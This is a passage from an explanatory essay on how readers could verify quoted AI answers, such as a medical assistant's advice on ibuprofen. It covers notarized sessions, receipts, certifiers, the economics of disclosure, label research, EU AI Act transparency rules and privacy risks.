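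A notarized session gives good evidence that a server with CareLine's web address sent certain words, but very little evidence about the model that produced them. The response may include a model name, but the provider's server supplied it. The session doesn't show which weights ran, at what precision, or with what hidden system prompt. Grigor and colleagues, who tested the method on commercial models, assume that the service behaves as the provider claims. The evidence is therefore roughly as strong as the provider's signature on the same response. Matching the response to a certificate for weights w and configuration c still requires trusting the provider.

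The protocol can also make steering easier to hide. It lets the member conceal part of a session to keep his password or API key secret, and he can conceal the false premise in the same way. A reader should therefore insist on seeing the whole request except the login details. The member can also still select among answers. The notary sees the time and size of each session but not the contents or, in the standard mode, which server he is contacting, so it can't count his attempts at one question. Its record of the time could help expose an old answer, though.

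The extra upload depends heavily on how much text the member sends. For an upgrade planned for 2025, TLSNotary expected about 25 megabytes of extra upload per session, plus 10 megabytes for each kilobyte sent and 0.04 megabytes for each kilobyte received. A one-kilobyte question with a four-kilobyte reply would take about 35 megabytes. If the member also had to resend 20 kilobytes of earlier conversation, the total would be about 235 megabytes.

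In tests by Grigor and colleagues, a first message to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 2.5 seconds with a notary and 1.8 without. By the 32nd message, the notarized call took 6.6 seconds. That delay is tolerable for an answer someone plans to publish, but the software isn't finished. PSE's *TLSNotary*, a roadmap from the group behind the protocol, scheduled the first production release for the second half of 2026 and listed support for TLS 1.3, the newer version of web encryption, as paused.

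A secure processor can act as the witness instead. It forwards the question to CareLine's server and signs what comes back. Grigor and colleagues found that this added at most about 20% to the response time, but the question is readable inside the processor, so a hardware flaw could expose it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a wrapper of this kind, which called GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The wrapper's code can check the service's certificate to show that it contacted the real service. Readers must decide for themselves whether to trust that service.

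### Full context and the privacy of the person who asked

A reader who can see the whole conversation can more easily detect steering, reuse and false tool results. But that conversation may contain the patient's name, her kidney disease and a list of her other medicines. If the relayer asked on his mother's behalf, he may not have the right to share it.

A signed conversation is also harder to deny. Xing and colleagues cite a US criminal case, *United States v. Rinderknecht*, in which an affidavit used the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of his intent. They point out that courts currently rely on seized devices, admissions and the assumption that nobody altered the company's logs. Signatures would make such records more reliable as evidence, including against the person who asked the questions. Some messaging systems deliberately avoid creating such evidence.

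Guan notes that a chain of receipts can reveal which intermediaries handled a request and show that one of them changed the answer, even if the reader sees only hashes of the text.

The member could commit to each message separately, with a salt, and reveal only some of them. The reader would see, for example, that he had hidden two of six messages, but not whether they contained his mother's diagnosis or an instruction to call ibuprofen safe. He could show the hidden messages to a moderator the group trusts, but then the readers would depend on the moderator's judgment and discretion.

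A model in secure hardware could take the moderator's place. Duddu and He's system already lets one party ask questions about another party's private document and get a signed answer. The reader could ask, "Did the user tell CareLine what conclusion to reach, or give it facts about the patient that the post leaves out?" The answer might be wrong, and a dishonest member could write his messages to fool this second model too. The model also couldn't check whether the facts he gave CareLine were true.

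For a public post, it is usually simpler for the member to ask CareLine a new question without personal details, such as "Can an adult with healthy kidneys take one dose of ibuprofen with lisinopril?", and publish the entire exchange. Readers can then see what he asked and repeat it themselves. The new answer will be less specific than the one his mother needs, which he should keep private.

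## Can an audience act on the signal?

Suppose the member publishes his new exchange with CareLine in full, with a valid receipt. Below it, someone else posts different advice under CareLine's name and attaches nothing. Supporters of attestation hope that readers will trust the second post less. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Honest providers can prove cheaply that a certified model wrote a response.
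2. Nobody else can fake the proof.
3. Readers notice when the proof is missing.
4. Readers therefore give less weight to anyone who doesn't supply it.

If this is right, honest providers will offer proofs even if no law makes them, because readers would otherwise take them for dishonest ones.

### When silence gives a seller away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the classic versions of this argument in separate papers in 1981. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers.

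Suppose five medical assistants answer 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% of questions safely, and their providers can prove these figures at no cost. If nobody publishes a figure, patients can only assume the average, 85%. The two best providers gain by publishing. The three that remain silent now average 80%, so the provider at 85% publishes too. That leaves an average of 77.5%, so the provider at 80% also publishes, and patients can work out that the last provider has the least safe assistant.

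Even a small cost stops this process early. If publishing costs a provider the value of three percentage points, the one at 85% still publishes because it gains five. The one at 80% would gain only 2.5, so it doesn't publish, and patients can't distinguish it from the one at 75%. Signing a receipt costs almost nothing, but even the fastest full proofs of inference take dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer, and older systems needed far more. The provider's choice of method doesn't remove the cost of the certifier's tests.

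The signal can also be faked in some cases. A provider that owns its server may be able to extract the signing key, and watermarks are easier to forge than signatures. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* (2026) reports that researchers at ETH Zurich put false watermarks on human writing with over 80% success, for less than $50 in queries.

The argument also assumes that buyers know every seller has something to publish. Someone who wrote a post himself has no receipt to attach, and neither does someone whose AI provider doesn't issue them, so readers can't judge the honesty of either from a missing receipt.

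### Honest posts without proof

Suppose 1,000 posts claim to quote CareLine, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are invented. None of the invented posts has a valid proof, and a share c of the genuine ones does. The chance that a post without proof is invented is

100 / (100 + 900 × (1 − c))

| Genuine posts with proof (c) | Genuine posts without proof | Chance that a post without proof is invented |
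|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 10% |
| 10% | 810 | 11% |
| 50% | 450 | 18% |
| 95% | 45 | 69% |
| 99% | 9 | 92% |

If 100 of 1,000 posts are invented and one in ten genuine posts has a proof, the chance that a post is invented rises only from 10% to 11% when it has no proof. A reader who ignored every post without proof would reject 810 genuine posts to avoid the 100 invented ones. A post without proof is more likely to be invented than genuine only when more than about 89% of genuine posts have a proof.

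Current coverage is far below that. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a crawl of 6,845 images found 15 with a C2PA manifest, or 0.22%. Images are an imperfect guide to text, but text credentials are newer and probably rarer. At 0.22% coverage, a missing proof would raise the chance that a response was invented from 10% to 10.02%.

A proof helps the reader no matter how many responses carry one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that provenance in general can raise confidence in verified content even if most content stays unverified. The reader can therefore rely more on the post with a proof, but she has little reason to rely less on the post without one.

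### What readers do with labels

Most experiments have tested labels that identify content as AI-made. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment with a probability sample of UK adults, chosen because many earlier studies had used volunteers and reached conflicting results. Half saw an article labeled as AI-generated, and the other half saw it without the label. Those who saw the label thought the article was less accurate, but the label had few wider effects.

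CareLine's certificate shows readers that an examiner approved the model, which should raise their trust, and that an AI wrote the answer, which may lower it. If the loss is larger than the gain, the member will be more persuasive leaving out the receipt and posting the advice as his own. Experiments on AI labels can't settle which effect is larger, so someone would have to test certificates directly.

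Labels can also make people believe false content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants judged news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labeling the AI images made participants less willing to believe the accompanying claims, whether true or false. It also made them more willing to believe misleading posts with human-made photographs, which had no label. They used the label to judge the claim, although it described only the picture. Most participants expected people to lose trust in labels if even a few were wrong.

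The literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar result for warnings on disputed content. When only some items have a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how they chose which items to label. The review also covers an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with identical, human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling participants that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

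A missing AI warning therefore tends to reassure readers, while the disclosure argument works only if a missing certificate worries them. If the blood pressure group used both kinds of label, readers would have to trust a post with neither label more because it lacks the warning and less because it lacks the certificate. I expect many readers would confuse the two.

Readers may not notice a label. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) reports interviews with sighted and blind people about AI labels on YouTube, TikTok and Meta's platforms. When participants judged a video only by its content, the interviewers prompted them to look at the label, but someone scrolling through a forum gets no such prompt.

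Platforms also display the same evidence differently. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) shows how five platforms labeled one AI-made image with a content credential. LinkedIn displayed a credential icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the uploader chose to add it. On those platforms, a missing label may mean only that the uploader didn't add one.

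*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* warns that readers who do notice a credential can mistake a credible record of where something came from for proof that it is true. Golaszewski and colleagues partly blame C2PA's supporters, whose promotional material and public statements have sometimes claimed more than the technology delivers. On the post about ibuprofen, a green tick marked "verified" could easily look like medical approval. A safer label would be "CareLine wrote these words on 15 March in reply to the question shown. Nobody has checked this answer."

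Researchers would have to measure decisions to find out whether such wording works. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* proposes following one item from its creation to a dispute and giving each reviewer only the evidence they would normally receive. For CareLine, researchers could show people genuine and altered answers, with and without receipts, and record which ones they would act on.

### Who would do the checking

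Newsrooms already have staff who verify material. In TV Tech's *The AI Dilemma*, Bruce MacCormack of IPTC describes credentials as an "express lane" for media signed by trusted parties. Unsigned footage isn't automatically suspect, but it may need more manual checks, and an intact credential from an unknown signer gives editors little reason to trust the footage. Editors use a valid credential to save time and don't treat a missing one as evidence of fraud, which is close to the approach the numerical example supports.

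A member of a patient group has no verification desk, so software would have to check the attestation. That software could run in three obvious places.

A reader's browser already checks certificate chains for websites. It could also hash a marked passage, check the receipt and hardware report, and display the result outside the page, where the person who posted the text can't imitate it. It could do this on her computer, without revealing to the provider what she is reading. But browser makers would have to agree on how a web page marks which words each receipt covers.

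The forum could check each post once for everyone, which takes less work than having each reader check it. But readers would then depend on the forum, and large platforms have so far discarded most of the credentials they receive.

Unlike the other two, her own AI assistant could read the full exchange and explain that the answer doesn't apply to her, because the question concerned a healthy man of 35 and she has kidney disease. An ordinary program, rather than the assistant, should check the signatures and pass along the result, because a language model can make mistakes and a post can contain text written to mislead it. If CareLine's provider also makes the assistant, the reader has another reason to want that program to be independent.

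For watermarks and AI labels, the provider usually supplies the detector. IPTC (2026) notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each company's system in turn. By 2 February 2027, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must adopt a common way to find the right detector.

### Choosing the certifiers

Whoever writes the checking software also decides which certifiers it accepts. C2PA's trust list doesn't help here, because it covers signers' identity, not their ability to test a medical model. Browser makers could keep a list of certifiers, but some of these companies also sell AI models. A health regulator would know more about medicine, but a government could use its list to keep out models whose answers it dislikes. Patients could choose certifiers themselves, but few would know how.

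Competition between certifiers creates another problem if providers choose and pay them, because a provider whose model fails one examination can go to another certifier and publish only the pass. Suppose three certifiers work independently, and each misjudges one in ten safe models and one in ten unsafe ones. How often the reader's software accepts an unsafe model or rejects a safe one then depends on how many approvals it requires.

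| Approvals required | Unsafe models accepted | Safe models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Accepting a certificate from any one of the three certifiers lets the provider shop for a lenient one, while requiring all three lets one overcautious certifier block a good model. Requiring two out of three seems a sensible compromise if the certifiers make mistakes independently, and the figures are based on that assumption. If they all use the same questions, they will probably miss the same faults.

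Shopping among certifiers would be harder if they had to publicly log every application before testing began, because readers could then see the failures and withdrawals as well as the passes.

Two certifiers can also disagree without either being wrong. One might approve CareLine for healthy adults, and another might refuse it because it gives poor advice to people with kidney disease. A single tick would hide this difference. The software should instead show who approved the model and for what use, and a patient with kidney disease should see the refusal first.

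### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a machine-readable form, and make the marks detectable. Deployers, meaning organizations and people who use AI professionally, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

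A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the EU AI Act's transparency rules for AI-generated content. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Companies that don't sign still have the same legal duties, but according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), they must show by other means that they comply and may receive more requests for information from the authorities. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to add the marks.

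The marks don't have to identify a certified model. The table shows what providers should record in signed metadata under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

| Information | Status in the code |
|---|---|
| Whether AI generated or manipulated the content | Required |
| Name of the AI system, name of the provider, time | Encouraged |
| Model identifier and version | Optional |
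| Digests of the weights and configuration, or a certifier's approval | Not among the listed items |

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that providers don't need to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed.

The law requires little for the post about ibuprofen. CareLine's provider has to tell the member that he is talking to an AI. But a provider could follow the code and leave the answer unmarked, because the answer is too short for the code's watermarking rule and the code treats free text as unable to carry metadata. The member is using AI for personal purposes, so the duty to disclose doesn't apply to him. The forum only distributes what he wrote, so under the guidelines it isn't a deployer either, although the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve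 marks and labels.

If a hospital published the same answer as public health advice, it would be a deployer and would probably have to disclose the use of AI, unless a doctor had reviewed the text and the hospital took editorial responsibility for it. The disclosure would not have to name CareLine.

The code provides for one kind of transferable evidence. Anyone who uses a provider's detector can download a signed result that contains a digest of the content, the identity of the detector and the time. A later reader could check that result but would learn only what the detector found. Providers may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable.

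### Privacy and the exposure of sources

Records that help readers trace a text can also help an employer or a government identify a person. The human rights group WITNESS examines this risk in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, and Masnick (2026) quotes one of the group's scenarios in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. In it, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that supports C2PA and enters her name during setup. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports. Months later, she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organization, unaware that the file contains her name.

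Even without a careless default, a government could require journalists to register before their work can carry verified credentials, without any change to C2PA's specifications. Someone could also combine times, places and device numbers from many published files to track one photographer's movements, even if no single file revealed much. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) says that around thirty experts reviewed it, and quotes Mahsa Alimardani's demand that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure."

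WITNESS doesn't oppose transparency rules. One of its proposals, made in comments on a draft of the EU's code, is that companies be free to remove personal information from the records when the person concerned asks or the record doesn't need it (WITNESS, 2026). Under the published code, providers should leave privacy-sensitive information out of the richer metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user requests it. If the signer signs a salted digest of each field, someone can later delete a name without invalidating the signature.

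A receipt for CareLine's answer doesn't need to include anyone's name, because the reader wants to identify only the model. But the receipt can still be traced to the person who asked. Suppose a nurse asks CareLine whether a pattern of prescriptions looks dangerous and sends the signed reply to a reporter. The provider could find her account by matching the receipt's identifier or time with its own logs, and a court could order it to do so. The provider could delete the records linking receipts to accounts, but the nurse would have to trust that it had.

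Readers leave traces too, because a detector that runs on a company's server lets the company see who is checking what. The code requires providers to delete submitted content immediately after the check but lets them keep limited traffic logs for security. Readers can avoid this problem by checking a receipt on their own computers, if they already have the certificates and revocation lists.

### Small developers and open models

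Certification costs small providers more per answer. If testing one version costs $20,000, a provider that gives a million answers before its next update pays two cents per answer, while one that gives 10,000 pays two dollars. If readers distrusted uncertified models, a small provider that couldn't afford certification might lose its patients to a larger one with a worse assistant.

About half of the organizations that had signed the EU's code by July were small and recent companies, so marking output seems affordable. The code also makes allowances for small providers, such as letting those with fewer than a million monthly users charge for heavy use of an expensive detector. Having a certifier test every version would be a much larger commitment.

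Companies that run open models can share the cost of certification. Once a certifier has approved a set of public weights in a public configuration, every company that runs exactly that combination can use the same certificate. Someone who runs the model at home would need a full proof of inference for each answer, because strangers have no reason to trust hardware in his possession.

The EU's rules make a similar distinction. Under the Commission's guidelines, open-source AI systems have to meet the requirements of Article 50, but developers who release only a model do not. A forum that hid all uncertified text, including text from hobbyists with good models, would be much stricter than the law.

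### Speakers who never join

Some providers will stay out of any voluntary scheme. The provider section of the 18 November list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or DeepSeek. The law applies to those two in the EU whether they sign or not, so their absence doesn't show that they fail to mark their output.

Someone who wants to deceive the group will find it easier to cite a doctor than to invent an answer from CareLine. He can write, "My cardiologist says ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril." A conversation with a doctor doesn't produce a certificate, so readers can't hold the lack of one against him. If they discounted everyone without a certificate, they would also discount patients who really had asked their doctors.

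A narrower rule could still work. *The Generative AI Paradox* recommends starting with material whose authenticity matters most, such as official announcements and election information, and accepting that the rest of the internet will remain unverified. The blood pressure group could require a receipt from anyone who quotes CareLine and have its software hold back quotations without one. If CareLine attached receipts automatically, almost every honest quotation would have one, so a missing receipt would be good reason for suspicion. The post about the cardiologist would still appear, and readers would have to judge it as they would any other stranger's advice.
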